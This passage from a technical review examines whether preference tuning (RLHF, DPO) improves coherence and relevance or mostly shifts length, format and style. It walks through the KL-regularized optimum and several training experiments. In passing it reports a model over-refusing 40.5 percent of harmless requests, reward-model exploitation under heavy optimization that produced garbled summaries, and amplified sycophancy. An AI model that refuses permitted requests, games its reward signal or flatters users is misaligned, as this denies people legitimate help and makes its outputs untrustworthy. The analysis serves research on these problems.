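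Some of the fluency of an RLHF model may come from imitation, by way of the KL penalty. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) folds the penalty into the reward, which then has three parts:

$$r(x,y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The middle part of the objective rewards text that was already likely under the starting model and is therefore usually fluent. The last part rewards variety. Lambert warns that without enough restraint, a model can learn to repeat rare tokens that happen to raise the reward model's score.

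Preference tuning can also damage text in ways that its own metrics don't detect. *ECHO* (2026), which covers 17 families of base models and two datasets, reports runs in which the generated text collapsed while the model still ranked unseen pairs of answers well. A shift in the model's internal state that affected preferred and rejected answers alike caused the collapse. A loss that depends on the difference between the two barely penalizes such a shift. Across runs, ranking accuracy correlated at −0.78 with an external judge's verdicts.

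### Covering the examples or concentrating on favorites

Imitation and KL-penalized reward also differ in their effect on variety. The SFT loss becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to an answer that occurs in the data, so imitation tends to cover everything in the training text. Maximizing reward under a KL penalty amounts to minimizing the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is the ideal tuned model. Because this divergence is averaged over answers the model itself writes, it penalizes poor answers much more than the omission of good ones, and the model tends to concentrate on favored answers.

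If half the example answers are formal and half are chatty, a model too limited to keep the two styles apart could cover both by producing answers that begin formally and end in slang. Concentrating on one style would make its answers more consistent but lose the other style. On this account, RLHF should make style both more consistent and less varied because it leads the model to concentrate on one style.

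Large language models can represent many styles at once, and a model that can match its target distribution exactly reaches the same optimum with either direction of the KL divergence. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that how far probability concentrates on a few outputs depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on the size of reward differences relative to the starting probabilities. The direction may still matter when training stops early. In experiments in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), the direction used in reward training moved probability to a subset of good outputs within a few updates, even though the model could have represented all of them.

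### How the optimum amplifies a small preference

The ideal tuned model has an exact formula, which the derivation of DPO uses as its starting point. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. Fix a prompt and treat the probability $\pi(y)$ of each possible answer as a number to choose freely, provided that the probabilities sum to one. With a multiplier $\lambda$ for that condition, the quantity to maximize is

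$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \lambda\Big(\sum_y \pi(y) - 1\Big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$r(y) - \beta\Big(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\Big) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$, and collecting everything that is the same for all answers into a constant, yields

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

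The tuned probability is proportional to the starting probability times the exponential of reward over $\beta$. For any two answers $a$ and $b$ the constant cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Suppose two answers differ in one wording and raters choose the first 52.4 percent of the time, a figure from a word-choice experiment discussed again below. The odds of choosing the first are 0.524/0.476, or 1.10 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in reward is the logarithm of these odds, about 0.096. Dividing the gap by $\beta$ raises the odds to the power $1/\beta$, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is $1.10^{10}$, or about 2.6.

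| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Favored wording, starting at 50% | Favored wording, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 52% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 72% | 23% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 87% | 43% |
| 0.02 | 122 | 99% | 93% |

At $\beta = 1$, two wordings that start out equally likely end up in the same proportion as the raters' choices. At lower values, the model exaggerates the raters' slight preference. In an answer with twenty independent choices of this kind, the average number of favored wordings rises from ten to more than fourteen at $\beta = 0.1$ and more than seventeen at $\beta = 0.05$. A reader could easily notice this as a house style, even though no rater felt strongly about any of the words.

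The optimum also depends on the starting model. GX-Chen and colleagues observe that when two answers have the same reward, their relative probabilities stay the same as in the starting model at any $\beta$. A habit from pretraining or SFT can therefore survive preference tuning even if raters are indifferent to it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that without the KL penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring text.

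The example assumes that the two answers are otherwise identical and that the reward model has learned the raters' odds exactly. Distinguishing 52.4 percent from an even split with 95 percent confidence takes roughly 1,700 comparisons, so a real reward model could easily miss the preference or overstate it. The value of $\beta$ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

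Finally, training has to reach the optimum for the formula to hold. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that PPO approximates the formula when it runs close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model. A shorter run would normally amplify the preference less. But outputs can also become more concentrated than the formula predicts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that if a model can't represent the ideal distribution, a small $\beta$ can push it toward repeating a few acceptable outputs. The percentages in the table illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts for a particular model.

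### Quality and style in one reward

The same formula shows when preference tuning changes mostly style. Write the reward as a sum,

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + s(x,y)$$

where $s$ is the part of the score that depends on length, format and wording, and $q$ is the part that depends on everything else, including coherence and relevance. Real rewards need not divide so cleanly, but the sum makes the trade-off visible.

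Shapira and colleagues derived a theorem about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, that applies to any measurable trait $g$ of an answer. With $\beta$ as the strength of the KL penalty (their own $\beta$ is the inverse), the average of the trait changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(g, r)}{\beta}$$

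The approximation holds when the optimization is gentle. A trait becomes more common if, among the starting model's answers to a prompt, it tends to accompany high reward. Putting $q$ and then $s$ in place of $g$ gives

$$\Delta q \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Cov}(q,s)}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta s \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s) + \mathrm{Cov}(q,s)}{\beta}$$

More of the gain in reward comes from style when the starting model's answers vary more in rewarded style than in rewarded quality. If the answers are all about equally coherent, optimization can gain little by selecting for coherence, even if raters care a great deal about it.

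Suppose that $q$ and $s$ are uncorrelated and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.4, and that $\beta$ is 0.2. Quality then rises by 0.2 points and style by 0.8, so an average new answer scores one point higher than an average old one and has a 73 percent chance of winning a comparison. If the two answers had the same style, the difference would be 0.2 points and the chance 55 percent. Both percentages are correct, but a study that reported only the 73 percent would make the improvement in quality look much larger than it was.

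Traits that an answer either has or lacks behave similarly. If 97 percent of the starting model's answers are coherent, 50 percent use headings, and each trait raises the reward by 0.096, then at $\beta = 0.1$ training increases coherence to 98.8 percent and headings to 72 percent. Headings change far more, but the share of incoherent answers falls by more than half, from 3 to 1.2 percent.

Style can also change when the reward has no style term. If the SFT model's better answers tend to be longer, a reward for quality alone makes answers longer, because the covariance between length and $q$ is positive.

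There is good evidence that learned rewards depend partly on style. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), trained preference models favored a set of surface features (average correlation with their choices +0.36) that people, if anything, slightly disliked (−0.12). *Patterning in Practice* (2026) studies a reward model that relied on surface cues because they predicted the preferred answer in its training data. Fitting such data more accurately would not remove the bias, so the paper reweights the training pairs and retrains the model.

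Stronger optimization can reverse the direction of a change because the exponential gives extra weight to rare answers with very high scores. Suppose every plain answer scores 0, while 99 percent of florid answers score −0.1 and the other 1 percent score +0.5. Florid answers score lower on average, and at $\beta = 1$ their share falls slightly from an initial 50 percent. With stronger optimization, at $\beta = 0.1$, it rises to 65 percent. Shapira and colleagues give a similar counterexample for sycophancy.

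### When reinforcement learning should beat imitation

Swamy and colleagues ask why anyone needs reinforcement learning to use preferences. A reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so it can't contain more information about human preferences than they do, and sampling new answers adds no human judgments. They prove that RLHF and DPO produce the same model if the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. They also analyze a method that treats human examples as preferred answers and the model's own samples as rejected ones. The linear version of this method has the same expected updates as SFT.

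In practice, Swamy and colleagues found a difference between the methods when they trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. They trained two versions from the same SFT checkpoint. The first learned by DPO directly from human comparisons. For the second, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. Both versions used the same optimizer and settings. With GPT-4o as the judge, the version trained on the model's own summaries had a win rate roughly 10 to 12 points higher, whatever share of the comparison data the researchers used.

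Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, so the amount of sampled data was probably not the reason. Of the explanations tested, a generation–verification gap held up best, meaning that recognizing a good answer is simpler than writing one. A simple rule for recognizing good answers takes fewer comparisons to learn, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among models that do well by some simple rule. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the language model was about as good at picking the best of several summaries as a reward model of the language model's size.

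The explanation also predicts that the advantage should disappear when a summary is as easy to write as to judge. This is roughly true of two-word summaries, and for them the advantage shrank to about 1 point. It vanished when the researchers replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score, because a reward model would need the reference summary to compute the overlap, and with that summary, writing a good answer would be trivial.

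Coherence over a long answer seems much easier to judge than to produce, since noticing that a conclusion contradicts the opening is easier than planning an argument that holds together. Headings are easy both to recognize and to produce, so a model could learn to use them from a modest number of examples. If Swamy and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning should have its greatest advantage on qualities like coherence and relevance.

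However, the same explanation allows for a shift in style. On that account, training finds simple reward functions first, and "longer answers with headings are better" is a simpler function than "the argument holds together". If the two agree on most of the training pairs, the reward model may learn to reward length and headings instead of coherence. The experiments measured overall win rates, not coherence, so they don't settle whether this happens. They also compared two forms of preference tuning, and Swamy and colleagues extend the argument to SFT mainly by analogy and by citing similar results from other researchers.

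### Three questions in place of one

People often ask whether the gains from RLHF come from the reward signal or from a shift in style. That combines three questions, which need different evidence:

- Did the preference data cause the change? Matched checkpoints and experiments that replace the reward can answer this.
- Does the change lie in length, format and wording? Measurements of the text can answer this without any raters.
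- Would readers still value the new answers with length, format and wording held fixed? Only comparisons that control for those features can answer this.

The answer to all three can be yes. In the numerical example above, the reward caused the whole change, four-fifths of the gain in reward came from style, and readers would still slightly prefer the new answers if the style were equal. Other combinations are possible. A reward for length alone, discussed in a later section, uses no preference data but may still produce answers that raters like.

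Lambert gives an example from Tülu 3. When asked what RLHF is, the 70-billion-parameter SFT version answers in four plain paragraphs. The DPO version made from it gives similar information at greater length, with numbered points and bold labels. Preference tuning is the only training stage between the two models, and the visible change is mostly in format and length, even though the developers used a form of DPO that controls for length. The example doesn't show whether readers would prefer the second answer's content in the first answer's layout.

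Lambert objects to calling such changes "just style" because how information is presented is part of what makes it useful. If numbered steps make the order of an argument clear, they add some coherence, and a comparison that holds format fixed will understate what readers gained. But if readers merely take numbered steps as a sign of care, the same comparison removes a bias. Telling these cases apart requires ratings of coherence itself, from people who have read the answers closely enough to judge it.

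## Training experiments that rate each quality separately

Researchers can test whether preference tuning improves coherence itself by training an SFT model, applying preference tuning to it, and having people rate answers from before and after the tuning on one quality at a time. Few have done this, and two of the most detailed experiments, one on short summaries and one on longer answers to factual questions, led to different conclusions about coherence and relevance.

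### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues used about 123,000 Reddit posts whose authors had added their own summary of 24 to 48 tokens. The SFT models learned to reproduce those summaries. Labelers then chose between the two summaries in each of about 65,000 pairs. The RLHF models started from the SFT models and learned from these choices.

The main test was how often labelers preferred a model's summary to the one the post's author had written. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model 61 percent of the time, and those of an SFT model ten times its size 43 percent of the time. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a companion article from OpenAI, reports 70 percent for the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model.

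Labelers rated summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The RLHF models scored higher than the SFT models on all four, with the largest gain in coverage. Labelers gave a 7 for overall quality to 45 percent of the 6.7B RLHF model's summaries, 20 percent of the SFT model's and 23 percent of those written by the posts' authors. The SFT model therefore came close to the quality of the summaries it was trained to imitate, but those summaries were often mediocre.

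Coherence had little room to rise because all the models scored high on it, but coverage rose and fell with the overall score across models. Two summaries of a post whose author wants tips for a first date at the beach illustrate the gain. The SFT summary mentions a beach date with a girl the author met a few days ago and the question of what to bring and do. The RLHF summary adds that this is the author's first date ever, that it is tomorrow, that the two will cycle there and that the author is nervous. It also ends with "Thanks!", which adds no information about the situation. Both summaries are easy to understand.

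Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the RLHF models learned to write close to the length limit. To estimate how much this mattered, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices. It can be written as

$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ preferred})}{P(B \text{ preferred})} = a_A - a_B + c \log \frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}$$

where $a$ is a number for each model's quality, $\ell$ is the length of a summary and $c$ is the effect of length. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term. The 6.7B RLHF model's win rate against the authors' summaries then fell from 70 to 65 percent, and length accounted for about a third of its lead over the SFT model. It isn't obvious that this third should be discounted. A 48-token summary has room for a detail that a 30-token summary must omit, so some of the effect of length is an effect of coverage.

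However, some of what the reward models had learned was wrong. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7B reward model scored the improved version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while other people chose it about 76 percent of the time. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where posters are not asking for advice, the 1.3B reward model scored a summary higher about 66 percent of the time when the researchers had added "What should I do?" to the end. The larger reward model did so only about a quarter of the time.

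The gain in coherence also depended on limiting how far the model was optimized for reward. As Stiennon and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, labelers judged the summaries better at first and then worse, until higher reward went with lower human preference. In OpenAI's example, a heavily optimized model summarizes a post by a man who wonders whether he is too old for gymnastics. The summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", and the rest is worse. A less heavily optimized model summarizes the same post in a clear statement and a clear question.

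The researchers also tested the models on news articles, without further training, to see whether the models had learned something more general than how to please readers of Reddit summaries.

| Summary of a news article | Average length (characters) | Overall score (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B base model with examples in its prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| 6.7B SFT model, trained on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
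| 6.7B RLHF model, trained on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B SFT model, trained on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human reference | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

SFT on Reddit posts left the model slightly worse at summarizing news than the base model, while RLHF on Reddit posts brought it close to a model trained on news. The RLHF summaries were 48 characters longer than the SFT ones, and an extra 100 characters was associated with scores 0.38 points higher among the SFT model's summaries and 0.87 points higher among the RLHF model's. By those rates, length again explains part of the difference, between a fifth and a half of the 0.84-point gap between the two models. Copying an article's first three sentences also scored high, which suggests that labelers rewarded completeness. The researchers had told labelers to put less weight on how smoothly sentences read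 when rating news summaries, so these scores are weak evidence about coherence.

The researchers could not afford to spend a similar amount of labelers' time on writing better example summaries. Their results show that RLHF beat imitation of Reddit users, but a model trained to imitate careful paid writers might have closed some of the gap.

### A separate reward for each kind of error

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, studied ambiguous factual questions that need several sentences to answer. Each question came with passages containing the relevant information, and the human-written answers averaged about 65 words. The researchers fine-tuned T5-large, an older and much smaller model than GPT-3, on 1,000 of these answers. They then trained this SFT model further with two kinds of RLHF.

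Ordinary RLHF used one reward model, trained on workers' comparisons of whole answers. The fine-grained version replaced its single score with several:

1. Workers read one answer per question and marked the exact words that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and those that were false or had no support in the passages. They also noted whether the answer as a whole left out information.
2. Three reward models learned to predict these judgments. For relevance and coherence, a model gives each sub-sentence (a stretch of text that ends at a comma, semicolon or full stop) +1 if it finds no error and −1 if it finds one. For facts, a model does the same for each sentence. For completeness, a model scores the whole answer.
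3. During PPO, each score arrives at the token where its piece of text ends, multiplied by a weight.

In symbols, the reward for token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \sum_j \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $k$ is the kind of error, $T_j^k$ is the position where the $j$th piece of text ends, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere. The weights $w_k$ were 0.3 for relevance and coherence, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. The last term is the KL penalty, applied to one token at a time.

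The paper's example is a question about whether water boils quicker at high altitude. The answer's first sentence wrongly says that it takes longer, and the second correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature there. The false sentence gets 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for its error, a total of −0.2. The true sentence gets 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for being correct, and the completed answer gets another 0.3. Ordinary RLHF gives the whole answer −0.35 at its last token, which doesn't show that only one sentence was wrong.

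Workers then marked errors in the models' answers to 200 test questions. Ordinary RLHF had far fewer factual errors than SFT but produced more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text. Fine-grained RLHF had fewer errors of both kinds than either of the other two. The trained reward models, used to detect errors on all 948 test questions, ranked the models similarly, with one exception.

| Model | Sub-sentences flagged as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Sentences flagged for factual errors | Completeness score |
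|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 1,000 answers | 48.7% | 25.1% | −0.05 |
| SFT on all 3,853 answers | 49.2% | 24.4% | 0.04 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 51.8% | 21.9% | 0.10 |
| Fine-grained RLHF | 48.7% | 18.4% | 0.14 |

On relevance and coherence, fine-grained RLHF only tied with SFT. This is a weak result because the model had trained against the same detector that produced the score. The detector was right about 70 percent of the time, so its error rates are rough. The safest reading is that ordinary RLHF made these errors somewhat more common, and that separate rewards reversed the increase and may have brought errors slightly below the SFT level. Wu and colleagues describe the improvement from RLHF on these errors as little or none.

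The category also counts off-topic background information, repeated phrases and sentences that contradict the one before as the same kind of error, so the experiment can't show whether coherence itself fell. Further tests suggest that much of the problem was relevance. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, answers became 76 percent longer and copied heavily from the passages. The completeness score rose sharply, while the share of sub-sentences without a flagged error fell from 52 to 25 percent. Raising the weight on relevance made answers shorter, with more factual errors and omissions. A rater who prefers full answers can therefore unintentionally push a model toward less relevant ones.

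The overall comparisons also produced a weak reward model, which predicted workers' choices only 57 percent of the time, while the completeness model was right in 71 percent of pairs. Workers agreed with each other more when they marked specific errors than when they compared whole answers, although both tasks took about six minutes per question.

In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues varied the timing of the reward but not the kind of error it measured. They trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic language, using an automatic toxicity score as the only reward. They also measured perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to another language model and a rough sign of poor fluency. Scoring the finished text raised perplexity from 9.6 to 11.8. Scoring after every sentence raised it only to 9.8 and reduced toxicity further. More precise feedback therefore seems to damage the text less, even when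 it concerns a single fault.

It is less clear how much readers valued the difference. When asked which answer was better overall, workers chose fine-grained RLHF in 61 of the 200 cases (30.5 percent) and ordinary RLHF in 49 (24.5 percent), and called the rest ties. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

### Chain of Hindsight, InstructGPT and BabyStories

*Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) describes a training method that uses preferences but no reinforcement learning. During training, the model sees a prompt followed by a worse answer labeled "Bad" and a better one labeled "Good", and learns to predict the answers. After training, it receives a prompt with the label "Good" and writes an answer. Seventy-five labelers compared its summaries of Reddit posts with those of other models on accuracy, coherence and coverage, and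 could choose a tie.

The labelers preferred Chain of Hindsight to SFT on coherence by 43.9 percent to 30.5 percent. This SFT model trained only on the preferred answers, so the result is evidence that learning from comparisons can improve coherence more than imitating good examples does.

The labelers did not compare RLHF with SFT directly, but they compared each with Chain of Hindsight, which allows a rough estimate. Excluding ties, they preferred Chain of Hindsight on coherence by 1.44 to 1 over SFT and by 1.52 to 1 over RLHF. Under the Bradley–Terry model, dividing the first ratio by the second gives the odds that RLHF would beat SFT, which are 0.95 to 1, or a 49 percent chance.

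| Quality | Chain of Hindsight against SFT (wins–losses, %) | Chain of Hindsight against RLHF (wins–losses, %) | Estimated win rate of RLHF against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41.9–25.5 | 38.7–31.8 | 57% |
| Coherence | 43.9–30.5 | 47.9–31.6 | 49% |
| Coverage | 46.1–28.5 | 49.2–28.9 | 49% |

On this estimate, RLHF made summaries more accurate but left coherence unchanged, much as in the question-answering experiment. The same calculation gives SFT a 75 percent chance of beating the base model on coherence, so imitation had already produced most of the gain. These figures should be treated with caution because preferences need not follow the Bradley–Terry model, and because Liu and colleagues wanted to beat RLHF, though they report tuning it carefully. Still, an SFT model trained to make disliked answers less probable lost to Chain of Hindsight on coherence by 62.4 percent to 21.8,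 a much wider margin than plain SFT's, which suggests that merely penalizing bad answers is not enough.

The InstructGPT experiment is the best-known comparison of SFT and RLHF, but it provides less evidence about these qualities. Ouyang and colleagues report that labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the SFT model of the same size about 73 percent of the time. Labelers who had produced none of the training data ranked the models similarly, so the gain did not depend on the tastes of a single team. But none of the labelers rated coherence or style. The closest they came to rating contextual relevance was recording whether an answer attempted the right task and obeyed explicit constraints. The RLHF models did better than GPT-3 on both, but that difference includes the effect of SFT. Ouyang and colleagues also mention that InstructGPT could give long, hedging answers to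 simple questions, which is a failure of relevance.

In *BabyStories*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested much smaller models, two versions of GPT-2 with 125 million and 774 million parameters. They pretrained both on about 100 million words, roughly as many as a child has encountered by early adolescence. Two students picked the best and worst of four stories for each of 100 prompts, which yielded 500 preference pairs. The researchers then ran PPO on the pretrained models without SFT. A graduate student rated stories written for 100 new prompts on a scale of 1 to 10.

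| Quality | Small model, before and after PPO | Large model, before and after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 7.84 → 6.82 | 7.65 → 7.62 |
| Creativity | 6.11 → 5.66 | 6.23 → 6.21 |
| Consistency with the story's opening | 3.49 → 3.37 | 3.94 → 4.48 |
| Plot coherence | 1.94 → 1.89 | 2.35 → 2.87 |

The large model improved on the two qualities closest to relevance and coherence, while the small one got worse at grammar and creativity and sometimes kept repeating the same sentence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain size to benefit. But the gain in plot coherence is significant only at the 10 percent level, and one such result among eight comparisons is likely by chance. Even after PPO, the plots scored below 3 out of 10.

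One example suggests that the improvement was more in staying on topic than in making sense. After an opening in which the narrator is driving into a McDonald's, the large model originally switched to someone who had to get back to work. After PPO, it wrote "I didn't know how to drive, but I thought it was great fun." The rater raised the plot score from 1 to 7, although the new sentence seems inconsistent with a narrator who is already driving.

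### Later models and training methods

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) repeated the Reddit experiment with two modern base models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. After SFT, they applied DPO, PPO, KTO, ORPO or GRPO. KTO learns from single answers labeled desirable or undesirable. ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss and needs no reference model. GRPO is related to PPO and scores each answer against the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. An LLM judge, GPT-5-nano, compared each summary with one written by a person. The table gives win rates for Llama models trained only on Reddit data.

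| Training | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| SFT, then KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% |
| SFT, then ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |

Four of the five methods beat SFT on news by at least 15 points, which agrees with the transfer that Stiennon and colleagues found. On Reddit posts, the methods' results vary so much that "preference tuning" can hardly be considered a single treatment. DPO gained 30 points over SFT, while PPO lost 15. Karouzos and colleagues attribute PPO's loss to its instability and to partial forgetting of the Reddit task. The judge gave only overall verdicts, so the large gains could come from coverage, coherence, length or style.

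The same experiment offers some evidence on style. The researchers generated 16 summaries for each of 500 articles and measured how much they differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The score was 0.46 after SFT, 0.32 after ORPO and 0.24 after DPO. A user who asks the DPO model the same question twice will get more similar answers than from the other two models. This consistency reflects narrower content as well as a steadier style.

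Consistency can also conflict with relevance. In another test, models trained on answers from a forum for engineers had to answer cooking questions. Asked whether vegetables under a roasting turkey flavor the meat, a DPO model wrote mostly about fat, smoke and the risk of an oven fire. Karouzos and colleagues then reran the judge with instructions to penalize answers written in an engineer's manner. The win rate fell by 3.8 points for the DPO model and 3.0 points for the SFT model, so preference tuning caused little of the mismatch. It also helped little on these questions. Under the original instructions, the DPO model's win rate was 61.5 percent and the SFT model's was 60.1 percent.

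Few recent papers that compare SFT and DPO score coherence separately. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) does so for models that help people reconsider how they explain events in their lives. The researchers started with DeepSeek-R1-8B, which had already been trained to answer questions, and trained it further by either SFT on preferred answers or DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For coherence, an LLM judge gave the original model 4.73, the SFT version 4.54 and the DPO version 4.82. DPO also produced much larger gains than SFT on the three scales that measured the task.

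The paper attributes the drop under SFT to forgetting and argues that DPO prevents this by keeping the model close to its starting point. That is plausible, since the plain SFT loss has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. But DPO also uses rejected answers, which SFT does not, and only a version of SFT with a KL penalty could separate the two explanations. The result is mainly a reason not to treat SFT as a neutral baseline. When the starting model already writes well, imitating a narrow set of examples can make it less coherent, which makes preference tuning look better by comparison.

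In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), researchers trained a model to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, a West African language, and the two training stages improved different qualities. SFT made the model's refusals more fluent, but one version also refused 40.5 percent of harmless requests. DPO cut that figure to 11 percent, making responses clearly more relevant to what users had asked, but it did not teach the model fluent Hausa. The paper attributes this to DPO rewarding a preferred answer only relative to a rejected one. If the pairs contrast refusing with complying, better Hausa does little to lower the loss.

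### What could reconcile the results

The results of the two main experiments are more similar than their conclusions suggest. In both experiments, ordinary RLHF made text more accurate and more complete. The results differ only on coherence and relevance, and several differences in design could explain that.

| Design | Reddit summaries | Answers to factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Length of human-written text | 24 to 48 tokens | About 65 words on average |
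| Examples for SFT | About 117,000, by Reddit users | 1,000, by annotators |
| Comparisons for the reward model | About 65,000 | At most about 17,000 |
| Reward model's agreement with raters | About 70% | 57% |
| Penalty for irrelevant text | None on the coverage scale | Raters marked every irrelevant phrase |

The most important difference for relevance is probably what the raters had to look for. Labelers of Reddit summaries lowered the coverage score for omissions but not for unnecessary phrases, which workers in the question-answering experiment had to mark. An RLHF model that adds both useful and useless material will therefore do better on coverage but worse when raters mark unnecessary phrases.

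The length limit has a similar effect. A summary of at most 48 tokens has little room for padding, so a model that learns to include more has to choose important details. A longer answer, written with access to source passages, has room for unnecessary background. Length could also affect coherence, because a model has few chances to contradict or repeat itself in a short text, and the SFT models' summaries were already clear.

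The quality of the reward is a third possible explanation. On summaries from the 6.7B SFT model, the 6.7B reward model agreed with labelers 70 percent of the time, about as often as the labelers agreed with each other. A reward model that is right 57 percent of the time gives reinforcement learning much more noise to exploit. This would explain why more specific feedback on the same questions helped, although the fine-grained rewards differed in timing and subject as well as in accuracy. No experiment here raised the accuracy of an overall reward while keeping everything else fixed.

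The choice of evaluator can change the direction of a result. *AD4EDU* (2026) compares SFT and DPO models that describe the visual content of university lectures. DPO had no reliable advantage in head-to-head comparisons or on most automatic metrics, but a judge that scored descriptions against a rubric rated it higher, 6.32 to 5.37. In *Enhancing Paraphrase Type Generation* (2025), people ranked a DPO model's paraphrases first more often than an SFT model's, but their rankings combined correctness with adherence to the requested type of paraphrase. Neither result provides much evidence about coherence.

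Finally, SFT baselines vary widely in strength. Ouyang and colleagues compared their own SFT model with versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections of standard language tasks. Their SFT model was trained on far fewer examples, but these resembled real requests. The FLAN version won 30 percent of comparisons against it, and the T0 version won 27 percent. Better-chosen examples thus gave the SFT model nearly as large an advantage over these versions as RLHF gave over the SFT model.

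Karouzos and colleagues found that preference tuning can add nothing after SFT on strong examples. They had a larger model write summaries of news articles and trained Llama on them. With SFT alone, Llama won 83.4 percent of comparisons on news. Adding DPO, with the larger model's summaries as preferred answers and the human ones as rejected answers, lowered this to 78.5 percent. On Reddit posts, both versions won about 96 percent.

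Those win rates don't account for stylistic repetition across summaries. The DPO model trained on the larger model's summaries used the same opening, "The article discusses", for articles about food trends, a Greek island and football, and continued with phrases such as "The author describes". The full pattern appeared in about 10 percent of its summaries, nearly the same rate as in the larger model's own, but in only about 0.2 percent of those by people or by models trained on the Reddit data. Each summary was coherent and relevant when read alone, and the judge could not detect the repetition because it saw one article at a time.

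## Experiments in conversation and in an assigned style

In most of the experiments above, a person or an LLM judge compared single answers to prompts chosen by researchers. In ordinary use, people ask their own questions, reply to what the model wrote and sometimes ask it to keep to a particular style. Studies of these situations can test whether preference tuning makes a model's answers more relevant to real users, and whether its style stays consistent over many turns.

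### A blind comparison with 530 users

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited back people who had rated chatbot answers in 2023 for an earlier dataset called PRISM. That dataset contains about 68,000 ratings from 1,500 people. In September 2025, 530 of them, from 52 countries, talked with four models without knowing which was which:

- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as Meta released it.
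- The pooled model was the generic model after DPO on the ratings of all PRISM participants together.
- The personalized model also learned something separate about each participant from that person's own ratings.
- The prompted model was a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters whose prompt described the participant.

What the personalized model learned about each participant took the form of ten vectors, which it reads before the user's prompt. Its training applies the DPO loss twice, once with the vectors for participant $u$ and once with generic vectors $u_0$:

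$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha \log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w,u) - s_\theta(x,y_l,u)\big) + (1-\alpha)\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w,u_0) - s_\theta(x,y_l,u_0)\big)\big]$$

Here $s_\theta$ is DPO's implicit score, and a larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to individual tastes.

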